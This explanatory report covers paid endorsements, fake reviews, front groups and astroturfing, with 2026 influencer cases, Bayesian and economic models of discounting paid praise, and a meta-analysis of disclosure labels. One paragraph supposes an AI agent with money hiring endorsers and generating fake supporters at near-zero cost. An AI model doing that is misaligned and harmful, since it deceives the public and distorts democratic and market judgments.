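# Why bought endorsements and fake grassroots campaigns lose credibility

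## What are bought endorsements and fake grassroots campaigns?

A bought endorsement is praise for a product, policy or candidate that seems to come from somebody independent but is paid for by a sponsor, someone with a stake in the matter. In a fake grassroots campaign, a single sponsor pays to make it seem that many people have spoken up unprompted. Companies, trade associations, governments and political campaigns have all used these tactics.

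Learning that an endorsement was paid for can make it less persuasive even though its wording stays the same, as a case from the 2026 race for governor of California shows. On 8 May a TikTok user who described herself as a "so-cal girlypop" admitted to viewers that she hadn't expected the most progressive candidate to be a billionaire, but said they should look at the policies. That is mildly persuasive coming from a local voter who has surprised herself. In a story that also ran as LAist's *Can you trust that post about Tom Steyer?* (2026), the news site CalMatters reported that the billionaire's campaign was paying her. On a site where clients can hire her, she gave her location as Pennsylvania, and her other videos promoted things like facial cleansing bars and baby wagons. Accounts linked to her had put out 34 posts in ten days, either for the candidate, Tom Steyer, or against his main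 Democratic rival, Xavier Becerra. The reporters also obtained a memo in which the campaign's digital firm warned creators that the word "billionaire" was Steyer's "biggest sticking point". Given that memo, her admission looks a lot like a prepared reply to a known objection.

Steyer's spokesman replied that the campaign required creators by contract to disclose the payments and did not review their posts in advance. She added a disclaimer after two Becerra supporters complained to the state's campaign regulator. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) notes that the regulator investigated posts in which influencers on Steyer's payroll did not disclose that they were paid, and closed the case without fines.

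### Four forms of bought support

A fake or paid review is made to look like an ordinary customer's. The US Consumer Reviews Rule prohibits fake reviews, reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience, and reviews by insiders or relatives who don't disclose the connection, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. The TV Shop, a New Zealand retailer, posted reviews of most of these kinds. Its staff, sometimes for a reward, praised products online without disclosing that the reviewer was not a "real shopper", and some had never used the product, according to the Commerce Commission's *District Court finds The TV Shop staff wrote positive ‘customer’ reviews*. A note from the law firm Simpson Grierson, *Competition and consumer law update August 2026* (2026), reports more than 473 such reviews. The court's penalty of NZ$1,104,000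 also covered other conduct, including withholding thousands of low ratings.

AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) describes a more professional version found by Singapore's competition regulator. One provider sold review packages, at $139 to $219 each, to about 100 businesses. He used generative AI to vary the reviews' style and add local details and small imperfections. Some reviews opened with doubts but ended positively. People recruited on the messaging service Telegram then posted them for pay.

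Sponsored content is a persuasive message that a sponsor pays to place in editorial or personal content, such as a newspaper article or a post by an influencer (someone with a social media following), where it resembles the word of an editor or a friend. Michigan Public (2026) observed that music influencers now do roughly the job radio hosts once did, and that listeners take them for a "trusted voice" with tastes of their own. In March 2026, Australia's consumer regulator fined the retailer PhotobookShop A$39,600 for telling influencers to conceal that it was paying them (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining astroturfing*). A cheaper kind of sponsored content uses creators who need no following. Marketers call it "user-generated content", which the American Marketing Association defines as sponsored content that "looks and feels like genuine customer posts" (quoted in Wisconsin Watch, 2026).

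A front group is an organisation that appears independent while a sponsor with a stake in its cause funds and directs it. The tobacco company Philip Morris funded the National Smokers Alliance in the 1990s. The alliance ran mailings and phone banks that, as Rijo describes them, passed for smokers' spontaneous opposition to anti-smoking laws. A milder example is Friends of Glass, which calls itself a "movement" of European citizens in favour of glass bottles. Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inauthentic Authenticity* that a public relations agency runs it for the bottle manufacturers' lobby, and that its website and Facebook page do not make this clear.

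In astroturfing, a sponsor presents its own campaign as spontaneous support from ordinary people. Such a campaign can include front groups, reviews and influencer posts, so the categories overlap. The National Smokers Alliance, for example, was a front group engaged in astroturfing. Meta, the owner of Facebook, uses a narrower term, "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", for something it polices on its platforms, which is accounts that act together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. Scholars have not agreed on the limits of astroturfing. Alloing and colleagues reviewed 41 articles on the subject and found no stable definition, only a shared core, the intent to make support look bigger than it is. The message may be true even though the sponsor misrepresents who is speaking or how many people support it.

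### Why sponsors pay for other people's voices

A seller's praise for its own product doesn't tell a buyer much, because the seller would praise it whether or not it was good. Sellers therefore pay outsiders for their source credibility, which is how expert and trustworthy an audience thinks a speaker is. A speaker can have one of these qualities without the other. A dentist on a toothpaste company's payroll has expertise but may not be trusted, while a neighbour who likes the toothpaste is no expert but has no obvious reason to lie. Reviews and influencer posts rely mostly on the neighbour's kind of credibility. Because credibility depends on what the audience believes, an invented customer can have it too, until somebody checks whether that customer exists.

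Campaigns want the trust that followers place in influencers. Shaka Smith, a Los Angeles influencer, says of his more than 700,000 followers, "They kind of trust my voice" (Austin, 2026, *Trump was reelected off a big boost from bro-podcasters*). *Political Relational Influencers*, by Goodwin, Joseff and colleagues, draws on interviews with 18 people involved in influence campaigns and describes influencers, paid and unpaid, as people who "legitimize and amplify" political messages. In retail, reviews weigh heavily in the decisions of about 70% of consumers, according to research cited in *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026).

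Audience size seems to matter less than one would think. None of the "girlypop" videos passed 1,100 views, and the accounts that posted them had fewer than two dozen followers each, while Steyer's television ads were reaching millions. According to LAist, such posts gave the impression that he had grassroots support. They were also cheap. The agency's listing first offered creators $10 a video and later $1,000 a month.

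This shows only that some sponsors think the endorsements persuade people, not that they do. But Becerra's digital strategist told the same reporters that paid influencer campaigns lack the "punch" of organising, and that he wanted true believers so that no one would second-guess the campaign over who had paid.

### Disclosed, exposed or only suspected

How an audience learns of a payment matters as well as whether it does.

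Sometimes the sponsor, the endorser or the platform tells the audience about the payment, which is called disclosure. Smith opened a video for Steyer with the words "This is an ad", and his caption said that the campaign had paid him. His viewers learned about the payment and saw him being open about it at the same time. He believes the posts had an impact and says only a few followers pushed back, but he is not a neutral judge because he sold the ads.

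Exposure happens when someone else discovers a hidden payment and publishes it, so the audience learns of the payment and the concealment together. If trust then falls, it is hard to say how much of the fall is due to the payment and how much to the concealment. A study of labelled advertisements therefore can't simply replace a study of scandals.

Sometimes people suspect payment but nobody proves it. Between May and July 2026, a TikTok user called Jacob, "Green Bay born and raised", posted more than 100 videos about the cost of living in that Wisconsin city. He complained that he couldn't find a flat for under $4,000 a month, about four times the average rent. Wisconsin Watch, working with the Sunlight Research Desk, identified him as a professional content creator with another name, whose LinkedIn profile gave his location as Los Angeles. They found no evidence that he had ever lived in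 Wisconsin, and they found more than a dozen accounts making near-identical complaints about various cities in battleground states. The reporters searched campaign spending records but found no payer, and could not establish that there was one. A Green Bay resident had already guessed that the accounts were coordinated because of their matching usernames and the way they followed one another.

Suspicion of secret payment can damage an endorsement's credibility even when no payment is proven. In California, Steyer's campaign filed a complaint alleging that Becerra's had secretly paid two creators for their posts, but Becerra's strategist denied it. One of the creators had joined Becerra's staff a month after he began posting for the campaign. The other does not appear in the campaign's reported payments.

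An endorsement keeps its full force when nobody suspects it was paid for, and how often that happens is unknown. Willing endorsers seem easy to find. In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, invented a consulting firm and emailed 60 political influencers. It offered them up to $2,000 for a one-minute video backing a congressional candidate, on condition that they hide the payment. Twenty-one said they were interested and five declined, according to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026). The headline of NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) uses the word "agree" for this 35%, which is a little strong because they had only answered an email and had not posted anything. Known cases of hidden payment are the ones that were caught, so they probably make the practice look clumsier than it usually is.

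### Paid but sincere, or made up

A paid endorser can sincerely support the candidate. Smith was undecided when a friend he trusted told him to look into Steyer. He liked what he found, especially the promise to raise taxes on billionaires, and later made two ads for thousands of dollars. The friend had also taken money to post about Steyer, so Smith's support may be sincere and still be partly the result of an earlier payment to someone else.

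The account of "Isabel Mendoza" presented her as a "so cal girl sharing her thoughts" and posted only about Steyer. LAist reported that the woman in the videos appeared identical to an influencer based in Florida, so Isabel apparently didn't exist.

Many cases fall between these two. Carlos Eduardo Espina, who has about 23 million followers across four platforms, publicly disclosed that Steyer had hired him for $400,000. The campaign says it hired him as a strategic adviser and that his posts are "on his own initiative", according to Net Influencer's *California Gubernatorial Candidate Tom Steyer Faces Complaint Over Undisclosed Influencer Payments*. Outsiders have no good way to check the campaign's account.

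Alloing and colleagues sort such cases by whether the sponsor is sincere, meaning open about its role, and whether the public taking part is authentic, meaning that its members are who they appear to be. Friends of Glass has a hidden sponsor and real supporters, whom it has misled. Tweets that supposedly came from Amazon employees opposing a union had an obvious sponsor and an inauthentic public. This classification is useful, but it counts anyone who takes payment as inauthentic, which would put Smith in the same category as Isabel. That seems too coarse, because someone who watches Smith's ad may still learn what Smith thinks, and there is nothing comparable to learn from Isabel.

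### Where the word "astroturf" comes from

AstroTurf is a brand of artificial grass that became famous in 1966, when the Houston Astrodome installed it for baseball. Lloyd Bentsen, a Democratic senator from Texas, is usually credited with the joke about fake grass roots, and he did make it. Word Histories' *‘Astroturf’* (2021) reproduces the Washington Post's report of 7 August 1985 on the remark. The insurance lobby had spent more than $5 million and generated 1.6 million pieces of mail to lawmakers opposing plans to tax employee fringe benefits and the growth in value of life insurance policies. Bentsen said that a Texan could "tell the difference between grass roots and Astro Turf" and called the mail he had received "generated mail".

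The story has since picked up some errors. In one common version, the letters are about a tax on alcohol. Alloing and colleagues tell it this way, though they doubt its accuracy. The mix-up probably comes from a second remark by Bentsen. Barrett (2004), in *Astroturf*, a message to a lexicographers' mailing list, gives the 1985 quotation alongside one from the National Journal of April 1986, in which Bentsen used the same image for a liquor industry campaign of clip-out coupons. A third of the 190 coupons that reached his office had been altered by their senders to support the tax. Bentsen's remark is well documented, but he did not invent the term. In 1972 the writer Sam Smith dismissed that year's populist candidates as "a bunch of salesmen hawking Astroturf", and a small Nebraska newspaper made a similar joke in 1976.

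### Whether money can buy trust

The insurers' mail aroused suspicion partly because there was so much of it, and many of the lawmakers writing the tax bill called the campaign overkill. All these cases raise the question of whether a sponsor can buy trust, and whether the attempt undermines itself as it grows. A bigger campaign reaches more people, but it also involves more recruits who might talk and more near-identical posts that readers might notice. It may also teach audiences to doubt everyone, including people who aren't paid. Sponsors adapt, however, as the Singapore provider did when he told his recruits to avoid duplicate reviews and used software that took details from a business's genuine ones.

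Software like his relies on language models, programs that developers train on very large amounts of text to write fluently on request. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions for someone, such as browsing, posting or buying. Rijo mentions a firm, RedRover, that already describes its service as an army of agents publishing blog posts and Reddit content. An AI with money and no limit on how much it could write could hire endorsers, as Steyer's campaign did, and generate the other apparent supporters itself at almost no cost each. If bought support becomes less persuasive as it grows, that would limit how much such a system could gain this way. Otherwise, little besides detection and the law would limit it.

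## Why should a payment make an endorsement less believable?

Praise is informative when the endorser might have withheld it. A paid endorser, like the seller, would usually praise the product whether or not it was good. Basic probability makes this argument precise and also explains why many endorsers can provide very little evidence if one sponsor hired them all.

### One endorsement

Suppose half the products in a category are good. An honest endorser praises 80% of the good products and 20% of the bad ones, since tastes differ and people make mistakes. A paid endorser praises everything. Someone who hears praise can use Bayes' rule to update the initial 50% chance that the product is good. The rule multiplies the odds that it is good by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of praise if the product is good divided by the probability of praise if it is bad.

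When the audience knows that nobody paid, the ratio is 80/20, or 4. Even odds become 4 to 1, and the probability that the product is good rises to 80%. When the audience is sure of a payment, the ratio is 100/100, or 1, and the probability stays at 50%. Now say the audience thinks there is a 50% chance of payment. A good product then draws praise 90% of the time (always if the endorser took money, 80% of the time if not) and a bad one 60% of the time. The ratio is 1.5 and the probability is 60%. For any chance of payment p, the ratio is

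(p + 0.8(1 − p)) / (p + 0.2(1 − p))

Praise that may be fake still raises a shopper's estimate of a product if she gives it any chance of being genuine. With the numbers used here, even a 90% chance of payment leaves the probability at 51.6%. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2022) prove the general result in a broader model. They also prove that the rise is larger the less certain the shopper was to begin with, so newcomers to a product are the easiest to mislead.

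Shoppers are usually in this middle position. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) found that Amazon customers have a reasonable idea of how common fake reviews are but are bad at telling which products use them.

If the audience is certain that an endorsement was paid for, the probability that the product is good falls back to 50% but no lower, because the example assumes that sellers of good and bad products pay equally often. If sellers of bad products pay twice as often, the payment is itself evidence of a bad product, and the probability falls to 33%. If sellers of good products pay twice as often, it rises to 67%, even though the words of the endorsement still provide no information. Much of the disagreement among economists about paid praise is over which sellers pay more.

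### Ten endorsements

Several doubtful endorsements can together be strong evidence if the reasons for doubting them are unconnected. Suppose that ten people endorse the product, nobody dissents, and each endorser had an independent 50% chance of being paid. The audience can then raise the ratio of 1.5 to the tenth power, which gives about 58, so the probability that the product is good is about 98%.

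The result is very different if a single sponsor bought either all ten endorsements or none, again with a 50% chance. Ten honest endorsers would all praise a good product only about 11% of the time, because each has a one-in-five chance of not liking it. They would all praise a bad one about once in ten million times. Ten hired endorsers would always praise the product, whether it was good or bad. Unanimous praise is therefore mostly evidence of a sponsor. It raises the probability that somebody bought the endorsements from 50% to about 95%, while the probability that the product is good reaches only about 52.5%.

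| Unanimous endorsements | Probability the product is good, if each endorser was separately bought or not | Probability the product is good, if one sponsor bought all or none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 61% |
| 3 | 77% | 60% |
| 5 | 88% | 57% |
| 10 | 98% | 52.5% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 50.3% |

With a common sponsor, the second endorsement helps slightly and every one after that does harm. This conflicts with a result Akesson and colleagues give for their own model, that two fake reviews always persuade more than one. They say this holds if the reviews are "exchangeable", meaning roughly that their order doesn't matter. The order of the ten endorsements doesn't matter here either, but their argument also requires the chance that a review is genuine to stay the same as more reviews come in, and a common sponsor makes that chance fall.

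The crowd would be much more believable if some of its members disagreed. In this example, hired endorsers never complain, so if nine people praise the product and one complains, the sponsor can't have hired them and the product is almost certainly good. Sponsors can exploit this reasoning, which may be why some of the Singapore provider's reviews opened with doubts before turning positive.

The insurers' 1.6 million pieces of mail had the same weakness as the ten endorsements. A senator who believed that one lobby had generated all of it could learn little from the other letters after reading the first. Most campaigns fall somewhere between the two columns of the table, because a sponsor can hire some endorsers and mix them in with genuine ones. To judge how much weight the endorsements deserve, the audience has to guess how many of the endorsers were paid by the same sponsor, which is harder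 than guessing how many were paid.

### What people do instead of the arithmetic

People can discount a paid review without working through Bayes' rule. The psychologist Harold Kelley proposed in the early 1970s that they follow a simpler discounting principle, giving less credit to one possible cause of an event once they see another that would also explain it. Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010), in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, give the example of someone who finds the lawn wet and credits the new sprinklers, then doubts this explanation after reading that it rained overnight. Similarly, a reader who takes praise as a sign that the endorser likes the product becomes less sure of that on learning that the endorser was paid.

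Khemlani and Oppenheimer call it "explaining away" when belief in the sprinklers only falls back to its level before anyone saw the grass, as with the return to 50% in the example. They use "discounting" only for a fall below that level. Experimenters have found both, and it is unclear whether the larger fall is rational.

According to a 1995 analysis by Michael Morris and Richard Larrick, summarised by Khemlani and Oppenheimer, how far belief should fall depends on how common each cause is, whether it could produce the effect by itself, whether the causes tend to occur together, and how many there are. The second and third factors matter a lot for endorsements. Suppose an endorser accepts money to praise any good product but turns down half the bad ones. Her fee alone isn't enough to produce the praise, and her paid endorsement still has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the chance that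 the product is good from 50% to 67%. Sponsors also often look for people who already like the product. If fees and sincere liking tend to go together, as Shaka Smith says they did in his case, a fee is a weaker reason for doubt.

Researchers disagree about whether people discount as readily as Kelley thought. John McClure's 1998 review, which Khemlani and Oppenheimer discuss, traced many of the findings of discounting to questionnaires with a single scale that had the person at one end and the situation at the other. Anyone who moves towards "she was paid" on such a scale has to move away from "she likes it". Many of the effects disappeared when researchers removed this problem.

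Shaklee and Fischhoff (1977), in *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, suspected that people take a different shortcut, looking for causes only until they have enough to explain the event and then ignoring or dismissing the rest. A reader who does this sees the fee as enough to explain the endorsement and never asks whether the endorser also likes the product. Their subjects discounted less when they were more motivated and when the experimenters confronted them with their own discounting, which suggests that at least some of it is carelessness.

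The discussion so far treats a payment as one fact about one endorsement, but Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, considered what people learn about persuasion in general. Over a lifetime, people build up persuasion knowledge, which is their beliefs about what marketers want and which tactics they use. They draw on it to judge both the product and whoever is doing the persuading. *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* summarises a central idea, the change of meaning: once consumers begin to recognise an action as a persuasion tactic, their response to it changes fundamentally.

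A viewer who sees through the "so-cal girlypop", for example, no longer takes her surprise as a reason to believe her. That viewer may then trust the next surprised voter less, even one whom nobody paid. Kelley's principle doesn't account for this wider distrust, because one person's fee doesn't explain what somebody else says.

Persuasion knowledge affects people's judgment only when it comes to mind. *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, a study of how people rate brands, compared people focused on avoiding losses with people focused on making gains. The two groups rated brands alike when the intent to manipulate was obvious or when nothing hinted at it. When the researchers first made people suspicious, the gain-focused group reacted much like the loss-focused group. So how much readers discount an ambiguous post may depend on who they are and on what has just made them suspicious.

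### When talk is cheap

Economists tend to start from the speaker's incentives. They call talk "cheap" when it affects people's payoffs only through how the listener responds. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability when the employer doesn't. If Sally would be happier in the job that suits her ability, the employer can believe what she says about it. But if the hard job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim, because she would say the same thing in either case. Farrell and Rabin suggest that listeners start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

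An endorser who collects the same fee whatever the product is like resembles the second Sally. In Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, a speaker who always wants the listener to take the same action is a standard case in which no equilibrium conveys any information. (An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody could do better by changing only their own part.)

Many endorsers have interests that are only partly opposed to their audience's. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such a speaker can be believed if she is vague. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the endorser wants her followers to think it is 0.1 higher than it really is. If they trusted her exact scores, she would inflate them. But she can credibly tell them whether a product is "poor", meaning below 0.3, or "worth having", meaning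 above it. Followers who hear "poor" will guess 0.15, the middle of that range, and those who hear "worth having" will guess 0.65. If the true quality is exactly 0.3, she wants them to think 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses, so she gains nothing by lying. For any other product, the honest word brings their guess closer to what she wants than the dishonest one would. If she wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, even these two words are no longer credible.

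By this reasoning, an influencer who would lose some of their hundreds of thousands of followers after a bad recommendation can take a fee and still tell them something rough but true. The accounts that posted for Steyer had fewer than two dozen followers each, so they had almost no followers to lose.

### Why sponsors keep paying sceptical audiences

Economists use signal-jamming to explain why sponsors keep paying for endorsements even if audiences correct for the payment. In signal-jamming, a firm secretly distorts a signal that its customers rely on. The customers know that firms do this, but they can't see how much any one firm has distorted the signal.

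Suppose every hotel on a website buys enough reviews to add half a star to its rating, and guests, knowing this, subtract half a star. The purchases then fool nobody, but if a hotel with a true rating of 4 stops buying, guests will read its 4 as 3.5. Each hotel therefore has to keep paying just to stay level. Dellarocas (2006), in *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, calls this a "rat race" and finds that if honest opinions are precise enough, every firm would be better off if manipulation were impossible. Aköz, Arbatli and Celik (2020), in *Manipulation through Biased Product Reviews*, describe a similar arms race and mention a high-end hotel that offered guests a 10% discount for an "honest but positive review". Heavy spending on reviews is therefore weak evidence that the reviews persuade anyone.

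Mayzlin's *Promotional Chat on the Internet* (2006) presents a model in which bought praise is persuasive and misleads some buyers. She started from a 1999 campaign in which a marketing firm's staff posed as fans on Britney Spears message boards to recommend a new singer, Christina Aguilera. In the model, two firms sell rival products at the same price. Informed customers post truthful messages in favour of the better product, and both firms can pay for anonymous messages praising their own. A buyer reads one message at random.

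The firm with the worse product buys more messages, because its rival gets praise from customers for free. Suppose customers post ten messages for the better product, its maker buys none, and the other firm buys five. (Some costs and prices in Mayzlin's model produce exactly these numbers.) Two-thirds of the messages then favour the better product, so a buyer who knows about the practice is still right to follow whichever message she reads, although it will point to the wrong product one time in three. Mayzlin notes that if the buyer could tell that a firm had written the message, she would count it against the product. This is the earlier case in which news of a payment pushes the probability below 50%.

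The result depends on honest posters. Without them, there is no equilibrium in which messages persuade readers. Messages must also be costly to send, or the worse firm would flood the forum. Mayzlin thought that the need to hold a conversation ruled out automated promotion. That was reasonable in 2006, but it no longer holds because language models can converse.

Dellarocas shows that manipulation can even make a forum more informative if better firms manipulate more. Suppose a good hotel deserves 4 stars and a bad one 3, and the ratings are noisy enough that guests often confuse the two. If the good hotel buys an extra star and the bad one buys nothing, the gap doubles and guests make fewer mistakes. Good firms will manipulate more if extra praise is worth more to them than to bad firms. Gandhi and colleagues explain that this could happen if each step up in rating adds more sales than the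 step before, which is plausible when a website's search results favour highly rated products.

Aköz and colleagues find that price also affects which firms gain most from promotion. When a product is expensive, buyers want strong evidence before they pay, and those who are nearly convinced are more likely to be looking at a good product than a bad one. The firm with the better product therefore gains more from promotion. At low prices, the firm with the worse product gains more, and buyers are worse off. These results are theoretical and assume that buyers correctly anticipate what each kind of firm will do.

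### When paying is a good sign

The economist Phillip Nelson argued in 1974 that advertising can be informative even if its content isn't. He separated qualities that a buyer can inspect before a sale from those she discovers only through use, as LibreTexts' *Advertising as Information* explains. An advertiser can say anything about the second kind. But a seller loses money by advertising heavily a product that buyers will try once and abandon, so heavy spending suggests that the seller expects buyers to come back. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts turned this into a formal model in 1986. *A Dynamic Model of Brand Choice When Price and Advertising Signal Product Quality* (Erdem, Keane and Sun, 2008) explains that high-quality producers in this model get more repeat sales and so earn more in the long run from each customer an advertisement brings in.

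Suppose a campaign costs $800,000 and attracts 100,000 new buyers, each worth $5 in profit per purchase. If the product is good and each buyer returns once on average, the seller earns $1 million and comes out ahead. If it is bad and nobody returns, the seller earns only $500,000, a loss of $300,000 after paying for the campaign. Only the maker of the good product would run the campaign, so a buyer who sees it can infer that the product is good without believing its claims. Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality When Buyers Do Not Know the Sellers' Cost?*, give a related reason for conspicuous spending: it lets a firm demonstrate that it earns a healthy mark-up on quality.

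Without repeat purchases, the argument mostly fails. In a model without them in *Look How Little I'm Advertising!* (Bagwell and Overgaard, 2005), the high-quality firm charges more and advertises less than it would if buyers already knew the quality. The spending must also be hard for a bad seller to copy. If the campaign above cost $100,000, any seller could profit from it on first sales alone, so buyers could not infer anything about the product from it.

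Buyers also have to see the spending for it to work as a signal. Linnemer (2008) compares this kind of advertising to "burning money in public", and adds that sellers who can offer a warranty or a certificate have a more direct signal. An endorsement can't work this way if the sponsor hides the payment. Openly hiring an expensive celebrity to endorse a shampoo could work. Steyer's disclosed $400,000 hire of Carlos Eduardo Espina is a much poorer fit, since voters mostly can't undo their choice and a billionaire's willingness to spend is better evidence of his wealth than of his policies.

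### Where the theories disagree

The theories differ on how people should react when they learn that an endorsement was paid for. If good and bad sellers pay equally often, people should react as though they had never seen the endorsement. In Mayzlin's model, they should think worse of the product than if it had no endorsement, and persuasion knowledge could have the same effect if people resent the tactic. If visible spending signals quality, they should think better of the product, at least if it is something they buy repeatedly. To distinguish these possibilities, an experiment needs a group that sees no endorsement as well as groups that see labelled and unlabelled ones.

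Labels should also affect the posts that don't carry them. Suppose half of all endorsers take money and a new rule makes them all disclose it. On the probabilistic account, the credibility of labelled praise drops from 60% to 50%, but that of unlabelled praise rises from 60% to 80%, because readers know nobody paid for it. If people mainly learn from the labels to recognise a tactic, unlabelled praise could lose credibility too, and honest endorsers would be doubted because of the dishonest ones.

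The two accounts also differ on how careless readers respond. If people stop at the first sufficient explanation, as Shaklee and Fischhoff suggest, a careless reader who notices a payment label will discount the endorsement too much. If persuasion knowledge has to be triggered, a careless reader may miss a subtle label and not discount the endorsement at all.

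## How far do people discount content they are told is sponsored?

On average, people trust sponsored content only a little less when it carries a label. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) provides the broadest evidence. It pools results from 61 papers, with 57 separate data sets and almost 279,000 respondents, to compare people who saw sponsored content with a disclosure to people who saw it without one. The content included brands placed in television programmes, advertorials, blog posts and online games. The analysis uses 473 effect sizes, each of which measures how much disclosure changed one kind of response.

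The effects are correlations, where 0 would mean that the label made no difference and 1 or −1 that it completely determined people's answers. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the label scores higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't, if answers follow a bell curve. A chance of 50% means no effect.

| Response | Correlation with disclosure | Chance that the person who saw the label scores higher |
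|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | .255 | 65% |
| Understanding that it is meant to persuade | .257 | 65% |
| Resistance (scepticism, feeling deceived) | .110 | 56% |
| Remembering the brand unprompted | .104 (not significant) | 56% |
| Credibility of the message or source | −.132 | 43% |
| Attitude to the brand | −.108 | 44% |
| Intention to buy or otherwise favour the brand | −.023 (not significant) | 49% |

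Labels therefore do more to help people recognise an advertisement than to make them distrust it. Credibility falls by about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 0.4 points on a seven-point scale if answers typically vary by 1.5 points. Even this estimate is slightly high, because Eisend and colleagues adjusted the correlations upwards to allow for imprecise questionnaires. The effect on intentions is indistinguishable from zero, and that result is based on about 138,000 people, far more than any other in the table. This may be partly because a single mention of a brand rarely makes anyone plan to buy it, which leaves little for a label to reduce.

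A source's known lack of credibility seems to affect attitudes more than a sponsorship label does, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments differ in many ways. *The Effects of Source Credibility*, by Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, pooled 54 data sets in which people read the same kind of message from a credible or a non-credible source. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* puts the resulting difference in attitudes straight after the message at 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations. A sponsorship label moves attitudes to the brand by about 0.22.

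These averages can't settle which theory of discounting is right, because they leave out the comparison with people who saw no endorsement.

### Recognising an advertisement and seeing through it

A reader can recognise a post as an advertisement without thinking much about what the advertiser wants from her. Eisend and colleagues treat recognising an advertisement and understanding the advertiser's aims as two kinds of persuasion knowledge. They use a path model to estimate how much of the effect of disclosing sponsorship passes through each.

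In the model, recognising content as advertising makes people remember the brand better (a total effect of .36) but hardly changes their opinion of it (−.02). Understanding the intent to persuade lowers their opinion of the brand (−.33) but hardly affects memory (.05). Much of the drop in opinion occurs because people who see the intent become more resistant and find the message less credible. A label increases both kinds of knowledge, so a sponsor who discloses can expect its brand to be slightly better known and slightly less liked. Eisend and colleagues therefore suggest that advertisers reserve disclosed sponsored content for new products, which need to become known, and use other formats to improve a brand's image.

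The evidence for the model is weaker than the evidence for the averages. Experimenters controlled only the label and measured everything else afterwards, so people who already disliked a brand may have been quicker to notice a sales pitch. Some of the links in the model also rest on only three or four correlations.

### When the discount is large

The timing of the label makes the biggest difference. When the label came after the content, its correlation with credibility was −.42, compared with −.01 for labels at other times. A correlation of −.42 means that someone who saw the label would rate the content as less credible than someone who didn't about three times in four. Labels shown during the content did not reduce credibility.

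A late label is the closest these experiments come to an exposure, because the audience takes in the message before learning about the payment. But there is no scandal, since nobody has caught the sponsor hiding anything. Eisend and colleagues expected late labels to do more harm by activating more persuasion knowledge. However, late labels raised people's understanding of the intent to persuade only about as much as other labels did (.28 against .25), though the figure for late labels rests on just five results. Any extra harm might instead arise because people resent having already been taken in, or because a label at the end is fresher in their minds when they answer the questions.

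The label's wording also matters. Labels with the word "advertising" were about twice as effective as other labels at getting people to recognise the content as advertising (.42 against .20), and the few studies that measured credibility found no loss (.01, against −.15 for other labels). Labels that mentioned the intent to persuade similarly doubled people's understanding of it. So the plainest labels don't seem to harm sponsors the most.

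Labels hardly helped children and adolescents recognise advertising (an effect of .02, against .30 for adults) and did not lower their opinion of the brand. Credibility fell more in American samples than elsewhere, and more for products that people buy without much thought.

The effect of sponsorship labels on attitudes to brands also weakened by .044 for each later year of data collection. At that rate, the average effect of −.108 would vanish in about two and a half years. A decline this fast probably reflects changes in what researchers were testing as well as audiences getting used to labels. Eisend and colleagues tested each of these factors separately, so the apparent effect of one may be partly due to another.

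### Labels that nobody notices

Many people do not notice the label. In *This Post Is Sponsored*, Boerman, Willemsen and Van Der Aa (2017) showed 409 people in the Netherlands a Facebook feed with a picture of the footballer David Beckham drinking Illy coffee, posted by either Beckham or Illy. For 225 of them, the post carried Facebook's "Sponsored" badge. The researchers later showed everyone the badge and asked whether they had seen it. Of the 225, 59% did not recognise it. Fifteen of the other 184 said they had seen it, although their feed had not included it, so the true share of people who noticed the badge may be lower than 41%.

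The badge helped people recognise the post as advertising only if they noticed it. Asked on a seven-point scale whether the post was advertising, those who noticed the badge averaged 6.1, compared with 5.3 for those who missed it and 5.5 for those who were shown no badge. Noticing it made a difference only on Beckham's post, where it raised the average from 5.0 to 6.1. Illy's own post averaged 6.1 either way, presumably because people already expect a coffee company's posts to be advertising. People who recognised Beckham's post as advertising trusted it less and were less willing to like or share it.

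Comparing people who noticed a badge with people who saw none partly undoes the random assignment, because suspicious people may be more likely to spot badges. Boerman and colleagues ran a statistical check for this problem and found no sign of it.

Other studies have also found low awareness, though the numbers vary widely. *Informing Consumers about 'Hidden' Advertising* (Boerman and van Reijmersdal, 2016), a review of 21 studies, reports that 29% of readers remembered the label on an advertorial. For labels on television and in films, the share ranged from 16% to 76%. People can see a label and then forget it, but one of the studies avoided this problem by tracking viewers' eyes during a police series. The share of viewers who looked at the label for at least 80 milliseconds ranged from 8% to 94% across three types of label.

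The average discount doesn't seem to be small only because so few people see the label. If 41% notice it and nobody else reacts, the effect on those who notice should be about two and a half times the average. But in the meta-analysis, the fall in credibility was nearly the same in samples made up only of people who were aware of the disclosure as in other samples (−.16 against −.13), even though recognition of advertising was about twice as high. Only seven results for credibility come from such samples, so this isn't conclusive, but many people seem to read the label, understand it and trust the content about as much as before.

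### Influencers who say they were paid

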